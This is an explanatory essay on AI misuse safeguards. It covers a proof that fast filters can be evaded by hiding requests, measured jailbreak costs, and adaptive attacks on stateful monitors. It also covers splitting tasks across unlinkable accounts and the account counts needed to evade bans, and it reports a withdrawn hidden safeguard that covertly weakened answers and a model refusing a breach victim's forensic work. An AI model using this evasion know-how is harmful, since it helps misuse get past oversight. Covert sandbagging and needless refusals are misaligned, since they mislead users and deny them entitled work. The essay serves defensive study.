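The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes little work to create but a long time to solve. The creator multiplies two large prime numbers to get $n$, picks a starting number $r$ and asks for

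$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

This means squaring $r$, taking the remainder after division by $n$, and repeating this on the result until there have been $t$ squarings. Each squaring needs the previous result, so as far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help.

Take $n = 5 \times 11 = 55$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Someone who doesn't know the two primes has to start with 2 and square it ten times modulo 55, getting 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. The creator, who knows the primes, can shrink the exponent. Since $(5-1)(11-1) = 40$ and $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 40, the answer is also $2^{24} \bmod 55$, which takes about half as many multiplications. With realistic numbers, solving the puzzle might take a billion steps and creating it a few thousand.

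In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle, which takes too long for the filter to solve but not for the model. A filter could reject anything that looks like a puzzle, so the attacker hides the puzzle in ordinary-looking text. Language models make random choices when they write, and the locked request looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random numbers when generating an innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers these numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the request inside.

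Let $G$ be a source of innocent prompts, $G'$ the attacker's source, and $F(z) = 1$ mean that the filter lets prompt $z$ through. Then for every filter $F$ that runs much faster than the model,

$$\Pr_{z \sim G}[F(z) = 1] \;\approx\; \Pr_{z \sim G'}[F(z) = 1]$$

If the filter accepts 99.9% of innocent prompts, it also accepts about 99.9% of the attacker's, so it can stop the attack only by blocking nearly all innocent prompts too.

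The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is substantially faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights, and that there are too many possible innocent prompts for the filter to keep a list of them.

Keeping the filter secret does not help because the attacker uses no information about it. The same source of prompts works against every filter that is fast enough. Hiding the filter's scores does not help either, because the attacker does not have to send test queries. Replacing the filter every hour, or choosing one at random from a million, would not help because every filter used would still be fast.

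Shi and colleagues' secret grouping of image categories was different because the attacker had to guess the defender's random choice. Here the defender lacks computing power, and secrecy can't make up for that.

But the theorem proves only that no fast filter works for some models, not that Claude or GPT-6 has such a gap. The model in the proof has a special procedure for unlocking hidden requests. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that this behaviour may be contrived. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than the result.

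Ordinary models do have the underlying problem, however. Developers want filters to be small because every request goes through them, and a large model can understand things that a small one cannot. Ball and colleagues tested two small open filters on 1,097 known jailbreaks. Llama Guard let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the researchers disguised the requests in ways that took more work to read, the figures rose to as high as 88% and 92%. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers in a related study also got forbidden information from commercial chatbots, including Gemini and Grok.

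A developer can also run a classifier on the model's reply, which can catch a weapon recipe in plain English no matter how the user hid the question. Ball and colleagues have a second theorem about output filters, which applies even to filters that do more computation than the model. But it covers only outputs whose harm is very hard to recognise, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer.

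Anthropic's probe also falls outside the main theorem. It does very little computation, but it reads the activations of the model it guards. If Claude has decoded a disguised request, the probe may be able to detect that meaning without repeating the computation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, but Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals as well as comparable computing power.

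A different proof, announced by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in June 2026, leads to a similar conclusion. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev used the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. NIST notes that the proof does not help anyone find the prompts that get through. Vassilev wants developers to keep searching for these prompts and fixing the weaknesses they expose, until finding a new one takes more resources than attackers have. Secrecy can make that search harder for attackers, though it cannot remove the weaknesses.

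### Hiding the block itself

The attacks on deployed classifiers relied on knowing whether the system had flagged a request. A developer could try to hide this too by quietly giving suspicious users worse answers, as US agencies recommend doing to suspected distillers. Those users would then have to work out whether a poor answer was due to a safeguard or to the limits of the model's abilities.

How much this slows an attacker depends on how well they can judge the answers. An attacker who can tell a weakened answer from a real one 90% of the time needs three tries for the majority of their judgments to be right at least 95% of the time, while one who is right 60% of the time needs about 65. Repeating each of the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers 65 times would raise the cost from $330 to about $21,000 and make the attack much more conspicuous. The real increase might be larger,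 because a safeguard that produces a convincing bad answer may well repeat it.

Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard of this kind in Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026, and had to withdraw three days later for other reasons. According to a passage in the model's system card, its safety document, Fable 5 would give less effective help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) highlighted the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

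Unlike the safeguards for hacking and biology, this safeguard would not notify users or switch them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's own answers by changing the user's prompt, shifting the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to its weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original card, which still promised that Claude would "respond helpfully to user requests".

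The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were the ones most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic only later explained why it had hidden the safeguard, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," Anthropic wrote, and making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests, so Anthropic could release the model sooner and affect few innocent users.

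This argument has some merit. If attackers can see exactly where a classifier starts to block, they can look for requests just outside that boundary, so the developer has to block some harmless requests as a safety margin. Hiding the boundary can make that margin smaller.

The protest began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the policy would hold back medical research that relies on AI.

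Anthropic gave in almost at once. By June 10 it had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it already did for hacking and biology. API customers would also get a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake but accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons to stop others from using its models to build frontier models. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

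### Who loses more?

The hidden safeguard would probably not have hindered its intended targets much, because they were AI companies, which are unusually good at judging answers about AI. They can run the code that Fable 5 writes, measure how well it works and give the same task to a rival's model. They also knew what to look for, because Anthropic had announced the policy in the system card. Still, they would have had to check a lot of work, and some flaws in a large training system take days to show up.

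Honest users would have been worse off because they might build on a weakened answer without noticing, as might customers whom a developer mistakes for distillers. If a hidden safeguard wrongly affected 100 people and each lost two working days, they would lose about 1,600 hours in total. A visible safeguard that wrongly blocked 1,000 people for ten minutes each would waste about 167 hours, despite making ten times as many mistakes.

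The harm also affects users outside the 0.03% of traffic. Anyone who gets a disappointing answer about machine learning has to wonder whether it was deliberately weakened, and cannot find out by asking the model. If they suspect a mistake, they have nothing definite to report. By contrast, Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, could say publicly that Fable 5's safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy", because users could see when they were triggered.

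Hiding the block would hinder attackers more when they ask about weapons. An amateur cannot easily tell a good answer about a pathogen from a subtly wrong one, and testing the answer would be slow and dangerous. But a student or doctor who asked an innocent question might not be able to tell either, and a wrong answer about handling a chemical could injure someone. A developer using hidden safeguards here would need an extremely low rate of false alarms, which would be hard to measure without help from the affected users.

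Developers can still withhold some information without misleading anyone. They can tell users that the system blocked a request without revealing the classifier's score or which words triggered the block. An honest user who gets no explanation may have trouble fixing the request, which is presumably why Anthropic now gives customers a reason. Developers can hide account-level monitoring with less harm to users, as long as it only alerts the developer's staff and doesn't change the answers.

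## When is delaying an attacker enough?

A safeguard that attackers will eventually break can still be useful, but it has to hold for longer than the defender takes to notice the attack and stop it. Similarly, most locks only slow a burglar down, but they are worth having if the police come before the burglar gets in.

### Protection, detection and response

Designers of guarded buildings have long reasoned this way. A fence has to hold an intruder up long enough, after a sensor goes off, for the guards to arrive. The security consultant Winn Schwartau applied the idea to computer networks in *Time-based security explained* (1998) and a book, *Time Based Security* (1999). The condition is

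$$P > D + R$$

where $P$ is how long the protection holds, $D$ is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and $R$ is how long the response takes.

Schwartau gives the example of robbers who smash the window of a jewellery shop. The alarm detects them after a second, and they expect the police about two minutes later, so $D + R$ is 121 seconds. Ordinary glass gives no protection, so they have all that time to take what they can. If the glass took three minutes to break, the police would arrive before the robbers got through it.

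Fast detection is not much use without a fast response. In February 2014, a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight, told ground control about it and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss air force only flew during office hours, so it did not escort the plane.

For a model behind an interface, $P$ can be the time an attacker needs to develop a jailbreak, and $R$ the time the developer needs to ban the account or change the classifier. Suppose an expert needs seven hours, staff review suspicious accounts once a day, and a ban takes an hour. Detection can take up to 24 hours, so $D + R$ can reach 25 hours, and the attacker can use the finished jailbreak for up to 18 hours before the ban. If software reviewed the accounts every hour, the ban would come at least five hours before the jailbreak was ready.

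Unlike a robber the police have arrested, an attacker with a banned account can open another and continue from their notes. The ban then delays the attacker only briefly, unless new accounts are hard to get or the developer has changed the classifier in the meantime.

Whether delay is enough also depends on the kind of harm. Nobody can take back an answer about a nerve agent, so the developer has to respond before the attacker gets the first useful answer. The developer has more time when someone spends weeks using a model to break into companies, because a ban halfway through still prevents the remaining break-ins.

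### How many accounts does an attack need?

The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, from accounts that were exempt from bans. Suppose an ordinary attacker tried the same thing, the classifier flagged half the queries, and the developer banned each account after ten flags. With $Q$ queries, a share $f$ of them flagged and a ban after $b$ flags, the number of accounts the attacker needs is

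$$N = \frac{Qf}{b} = \frac{660{,}000 \times 0.5}{10} = 33{,}000$$

Buying 33,000 accounts at a dollar each would cost $33,000, a hundred times as much as the queries. Few individuals could manage that many accounts, but the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation allegedly ran about 24,000.

The result depends heavily on the two assumptions:

| Share of queries flagged | Ban after 3 flags | Ban after 10 flags | Ban after 100 flags |
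|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110,000 accounts | 33,000 | 3,300 |
| 10% | 22,000 | 6,600 | 660 |
| 1% | 2,200 | 660 | 66 |

A developer cannot lower the ban threshold very far, because classifiers also flag honest users. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured for its latest classifiers, a programmer whose tools send 200 harmless requests a day would get about three flags in a month and ten in 100 days. The developer could avoid banning this person by resetting everyone's count each day.

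A patient attacker could then stop at nine flags per account per day, which allows 18 queries. With 1,000 accounts, the attack would take 37 days, and with 100 accounts it would take a year. The attacker would lose time instead of accounts. If the developer retrained the classifier monthly, much of the earlier work might be wasted.

All these figures assume the attacker does the whole search on the real system. An attacker who trained an imitation of the classifier and did 99% of the search on the imitation would send only 6,600 queries to the developer and need 330 accounts. If the result carried over well enough that adjusting it took only 20 queries, one account would be enough.

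Sharing reduces the effort per attacker even more. Once somebody posts a finished jailbreak, the next person needs one account and no search. If 1,000 people use it, the original 33,000 accounts average 33 per person. Banning accounts slows the search for a jailbreak, but only a change to the safeguards stops people from using one that already works.

### Defences that remember earlier queries

Besides flags, similarity between queries can be evidence of a search. Attacks that use only an image classifier's answers send thousands of nearly identical pictures, which an honest customer has little reason to do. Several research groups therefore built defences that store past queries and look for new ones that are too similar.

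Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, tested four of them:

| Defence | Queries it remembers | How it measures similarity | Response | Highest success rate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSD | Each account's | Average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Bans the account | 100% |
| Blacklight | Everybody's | Matches between short codes computed from groups of pixels | Rejects the query | 99–100% |
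| PIHA | Everybody's | Matches between codes that capture the picture's texture | Rejects the query | 99–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Each account's | Distance to the 11 nearest earlier queries | Rejects the query | 100% |

OSD and IIoT-SDA use a neural network to turn each query into a list of numbers, then measure the distance between these lists. IIoT-SDA protects a malware detector rather than an image classifier. Blacklight and PIHA use codes that are quicker to compare, so they can search all users' queries at once.

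Blacklight looked especially strong, as none of six standard attacks succeeded against it on any of three image sets. Blacklight clears its memory once a day, and its designers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest successful attack. If that figure had held up, a defender would have had ample time to respond.

Feng and colleagues got past Blacklight without having to wait. Blacklight rejects a query when it is too close to an earlier one, so their adaptive attacks used the rejections to work out how different queries had to be, then kept them just far enough apart. This raised the success rate of one attack on CIFAR-10 pictures from 0% to 99%, with an average of 1,540 queries. The same attack takes about 900 queries on an undefended model, so the defence added roughly 640. At typical prices for commercial image services,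 the added cost of the various attacks ranged from less than $1 to about $18 per picture.

OSD was even easier to defeat. It stores each account's queries separately, so the old attacks worked without modification when the attacker switched accounts after each ban. The attacks needed between two and 21 accounts on average.

Making Blacklight stricter did not help much. When Feng and colleagues raised its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of ordinary pictures it wrongly rejected rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. One attack succeeded 95% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA combined.

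These prices count every query equally, but an attacker can lose an account when a query is flagged. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, found that existing attacks on image classifiers would probably fail against a real security system because a filter would flag too many of their queries. Their own attacks reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, although some needed far more queries overall. If an attacker could achieve the same reduction in the account example, the number of accounts would fall from 33,000 to between 4,500 and 22,000.

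*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even stealthy attacks send a few hundred flagged queries, which is plenty to alert a defender. That is true if the defender is looking for them, but at ten flags per account, 300 flags would use up only 30 accounts, and the defender would have to connect those accounts to notice anything unusual. More recent attacks, such as those in *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), minimize a weighted total of queries, in which some queries count more than others.

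### Remembering conversations

This kind of defence is harder to build for language models. An attacker can express the same request in completely different words, so a monitor has to compare meanings. It also has to distinguish attacks from popular questions, because honest users often ask similar things.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that groups each request with earlier ones of similar meaning, whichever account they came from. When a group reaches five requests, a language model reviews a sample of them together. If it classifies the group as an attack, the monitor blocks the whole group and any later requests that fall into it.

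The monitor cut the success rate of one existing attack, the UK AI Security Institute's method, from 77% to 0%. It cut that of another, PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting its own jailbreak, from 80% to 9%. The researchers then adapted both attacks to the monitor. When they kept it from grouping the requests together, the success rates rose to 97% and 100%. When they instead misled the model that reads the groups, both attacks succeeded every time. An attacker could also trick the monitor into refusing honest users' requests about a harmless topic.

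These results probably understate how well real monitoring would work. The monitor had no account information, while a developer can also look at payment details, internet addresses and timing. In the main test of the attack that kept requests apart, the attacker practised on a copy of the grouping system with the defender's own settings, which a developer would normally keep secret. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if a harmful request got past the classifier, without checking whether a model would have answered it.

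But account information can be misleading. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tests defences that track each user's history, but acknowledges that attackers may rotate accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, send each from an account that the developer cannot link to the others, and then combine the answers.

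The benchmark's tasks need four requests on average. Suppose honest users send the same four requests, and the monitor cannot distinguish them from the attacker. If the developer allows at most 1% of honest requests to be blocked, the monitor can block only about 1% of the attacker's. All four of the attacker's requests then get through $0.99^4$, or 96%, of the time. If the attacker can retry each blocked request once, that rises to 99.96%.

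Sun and colleagues proved a more general version of this limit and tested ten monitoring policies under similar restrictions. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest requests. On task types the policies had not seen, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time and always succeeded within two attempts.

The proof still allows a useful defence if honest users keep the same accounts while attackers keep opening new ones, because a new account is then suspicious. But this advantage disappears if attackers can retry freely and learn each time they are blocked. Sun and colleagues conclude that the developer needs something else, such as reliable evidence of who is behind each account or a way to make new accounts expensive.

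### How long does it take to find a jailbreak?

None of this shows how large $P$ is for a current model. Davies reported the best-known measurement, a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours of expert time. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding and applying a publicly known weakness in one system took 10 minutes, while developing a new jailbreak for another took seven hours. The institute expects a novice to take far longer.

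Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against more heavily than almost any other harm. The same model was often much easier to jailbreak for other kinds of harm. Davies said the institute's team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours for those from others.

The time experts need to develop a jailbreak does not seem to have risen much beyond a working day since then. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. Penligent, a security company, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours. These tests concerned hacking, so they do not show whether safeguards against biological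 misuse have improved.

Automated attackers can replace some of the expert's time with computing. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models with software that combines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Its post *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

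| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

Some of the components came from public forums and code repositories that anyone could find in about 15 minutes. The prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it assumed an expert attacker.

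FAR.AI's test concerned weapons and hacking, where Fable 5 has its strongest safeguards. Fable 5 was easier to jailbreak in a study that covered a broader range of harmful requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker on 7,826 requests in ten categories. The strongest method succeeded on 6.1% of them with Fable 5 and on 11.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. AI4I (2026), the Italian institute that ran the study, says that the attacks that succeeded did so within the first one or two revisions, without a human expert.

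These jailbreaks worked for single requests and were not universal, so they would be less useful to someone who needs help with many steps. But a monitor that is triggered only by ten flags, or by five similar requests, would never detect an attack that succeeds on the second revision. Account-level monitoring needs a classifier strong enough to make attackers try many times before they succeed.

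### Responding faster

If a developer can't make a jailbreak much harder to find, it can try to shorten the time the jailbreak works. In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues tested how well a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A language model wrote many variations of each example, and the researchers retrained an input classifier on them. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for similar attacks and more than 15 for variations that differed more from the example.

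In the shop example, this is like replacing the glass after every robbery. It makes some of what the attacker has learned useless, which a ban does not. But the developer needs to see an example of a jailbreak first, so one that nobody reports and no monitor detects can keep working for months.

Fixes can also be too narrow. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but the institute could not verify that the final version worked. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific GPT-5.6 jailbreaks reported before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

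Bug bounties let developers buy jailbreaks before attackers use them. They make most sense for well-defended models. If a jailbreak costs $58 to find, a developer could buy hundreds without exhausting the supply, and would do better to fix the general weakness first. Developers can also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and said it would continue after release.

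Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. If a verified account cost $20 on the black market instead of $1, the 33,000 accounts in the example would cost $660,000. That estimate assumes the attacker has to buy them, but some of the criminals in a recent study appeared to be using AI accounts and access keys stolen from companies, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). A stolen account comes with somebody else's verified identity and a long history of honest use.

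A developer can limit access to a model's most dangerous abilities to people it has approved. OpenAI, for example, reserves GPT-5.6's most sensitive hacking and biology capabilities for trusted defenders. Approval reduces the number of people who can probe those abilities and gives the developer a known person or company to contact about suspicious use. It also lets the developer set stricter safeguards for everyone else without stopping all legitimate work.

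Defenders who lack such access can also lose time. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A safeguard made Hugging Face's main cloud language model refuse to analyse forensic data from the attack, which delayed the response and so increased the victim's $R$ in Schwartau's formula.

### Who is delayed?

Talos also has unusually direct evidence of how real attackers use AI models. In August 2026, it published an analysis of records that criminals and other hackers had accidentally exposed online, including their prompts to tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini.

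Safeguards delayed very few attackers. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks, because most users did not need them. The model usually cooperated once they claimed to have permission. After a refusal, one person switched to a model without safeguards and finished the work with it. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are in a difficult position because they also have to help professional vulnerability researchers.

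Lack of skill often held people back more than the safeguards did. One user with little understanding of programming got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic, apparently to run on nearly 2,000 Android televisions the user already controlled. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic tool, and the user then had to argue with it for every repair. Another user, a junior security tester, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

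More experienced people got much more out of the same kind of tools. The operators of the Hephaestus system divided their attacks among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow tasks, so no agent was given the whole plan. They broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that the models had refused. The operators, who were either criminals or a red team, exploited the same weakness that Sun and colleagues studied.

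The line between novices and experts is blurred. A French-speaking hacker whom Talos rated as a novice-to-intermediate programmer used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into an automated attack. The hacker listed 9,180 internet hosts as targets and collected files from 54 of them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic analysis of a year of investigations, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question whether technical sophistication is a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is.

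Talos could study only people who had left their records exposed, so its sample probably leaves out careful attackers. Most of its cases also involve hacking and fraud, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal. Safeguards against biological weapons have to allow for fewer legitimate uses, and the UK AI Security Institute's measurements suggest that they delay even experts for hours.

A few hours of expert work or $14,000 may be enough of an obstacle for an amateur working alone, but a funded team can pay for both. Breaking the best safeguards in FAR.AI's test would cost more than the $10,000 budget of a professional hacker in RAND's security levels, and about 1.4% of a criminal syndicate's $1 million.

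An amateur can still get past a model's safeguards by using a jailbreak that somebody else has published. A fast response helps a lot here, because the developer can find the same jailbreak and retrain its classifier on it. A funded team has good reason to keep its jailbreak private, so the developer may never get an example to train on.

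## What does secrecy cost the people who check safeguards?

Most measures that hide a safeguard from attackers also hide it from the researchers, auditors and officials who check whether it works. If these checkers can't find its flaws, the developer may not learn about them until somebody exploits them.

### What computer security learned from openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* what AI developers could learn from the long argument over secrecy in computer security. Like earlier critics, they accept that secrecy can slow attackers, but they object to relying on it, partly because it keeps out people who would help fix the system.

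Hall and colleagues think several habits from security engineering would suit AI. Security engineers write threat models, which list the attacks a system should withstand and those it does not protect against. Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers pay less attention to stating what a system does not cover. A developer's threat model might say that its chatbot should resist requests for weapons advice but may not resist instructions hidden in an email.

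Security engineers also learned to welcome reports of flaws. Companies used to threaten the people who made these reports, and some still do, but many now pay for them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and then publishes. Hall and colleagues think the AI industry has not yet made this change. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and developers have told some researchers to redact their findings.

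Organisations used to anonymise census records, Netflix viewing histories and other personal data by removing the names, and then publish them. Some experts doubted that this was safe, but practice changed only after researchers identified real people in the published data. This is a good argument for demonstrating attacks rather than only warning about them.

### When a patch isn't enough

The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI combined them with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked in about half of CAISI's attempts and would have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working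 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

Government testers also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges to get past Anthropic's classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), blocking that one jailbreak would have left the underlying weakness in place, so the company redesigned the safeguard.

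Coordinated disclosure works best when the fix removes the flaw. If a developer can block only one version of a jailbreak, publishing the method may help attackers find another. But a developer that runs its own model can deploy a new classifier for every user at once, while a software company has to wait for customers to install a patch.

Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion by AI researcher Sam Marks that biosecurity may be a better comparison, because its vulnerabilities are also hard to fix. They also point out a problem they have not seen in computer security. Once people know which measure a system uses to make decisions, they can learn to satisfy it without doing what it was meant to encourage. A classifier's exact scores and threshold are measures of this kind. There is therefore a stronger case for publishing how a safeguard works and how well it did in tests than for publishing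 its scores or a working attack.

### What testers miss from outside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss serious problems. Part of the difficulty is that a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone can test. If a tester sends $n$ random prompts and sees no failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

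$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%. A service that handles 10 million similar requests a day might then fail 3,000 times a day. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, so their success rate could be much higher.

Giving testers more access solves some of these problems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends levels between black-box and white-box access, which can include logits, probabilities and the classifier's responses. If a model would give a particular dangerous reply once in a million attempts, a tester who sees only text would need about a million attempts to see it once, but one who has the probabilities can calculate how likely the reply is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

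An outsider also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses every dangerous request, the refusals might all come from a classifier, in which case a thief who took only the weights would have a model that refuses nothing. Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to fine-tune a model, because this can uncover abilities that ordinary prompts don't. Documents, training data and the developer's own test results would help auditors decide where to look.

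Their claim that gradients produce stronger attacks is best supported for images. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. In the 2025 tests of twelve published defences, people without gradients did better than automated search. For someone testing a chatbot's safeguards, classifier scores and a copy of the model without its safeguards are probably more useful than gradients.

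*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access and lets the auditor test the system as it behaves in use. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risks of deeper access. A developer could let auditors run any test on the weights but not copy them, or have auditors work in a secure room under legal obligations.

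### What government testers found with more access

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers much of what they hide from customers. Anthropic provided unreleased safeguards, models with and without safeguards, design documents, lists of known weaknesses and live classifier scores. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes, models with some safeguards removed and the hidden reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off account bans for the testers.

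Anthropic's list of the testers' findings includes prompt injections, several ways of disguising requests, and an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its product, its enforcement of bans and its classifiers in response. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute agreed that non-public tools and details of the safeguards had helped.

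These reports come from the companies and their partners, and none compares the results with those of an equally skilled team using ordinary user accounts. OpenAI says that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures than the testers did. If so, secrecy protects the system to some extent, and testers need access to the secrets to find the failures they hide. By the end of the work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many flags that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

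Testers get this access only if the developer agrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders are often limited to ordinary queries. In a recent case described in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It can still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

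### Letting a few people in

Developers have begun to share some secrets with a few outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

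Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for similar arrangements. Evaluators who test only a finished model just before release learn little about what earlier versions did inside the company, or whether the company's monitors covered them. Apollo Research benefits from this argument because it does external evaluations, but METR's work also supports the argument. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

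On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

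The terms for three of the teams show how much the arrangements differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
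| What the company can keep out | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| What the team can say about it | Whether the redactions were justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

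Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, according to a Ukrainian news report that quotes the company (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo Research simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research's terms come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

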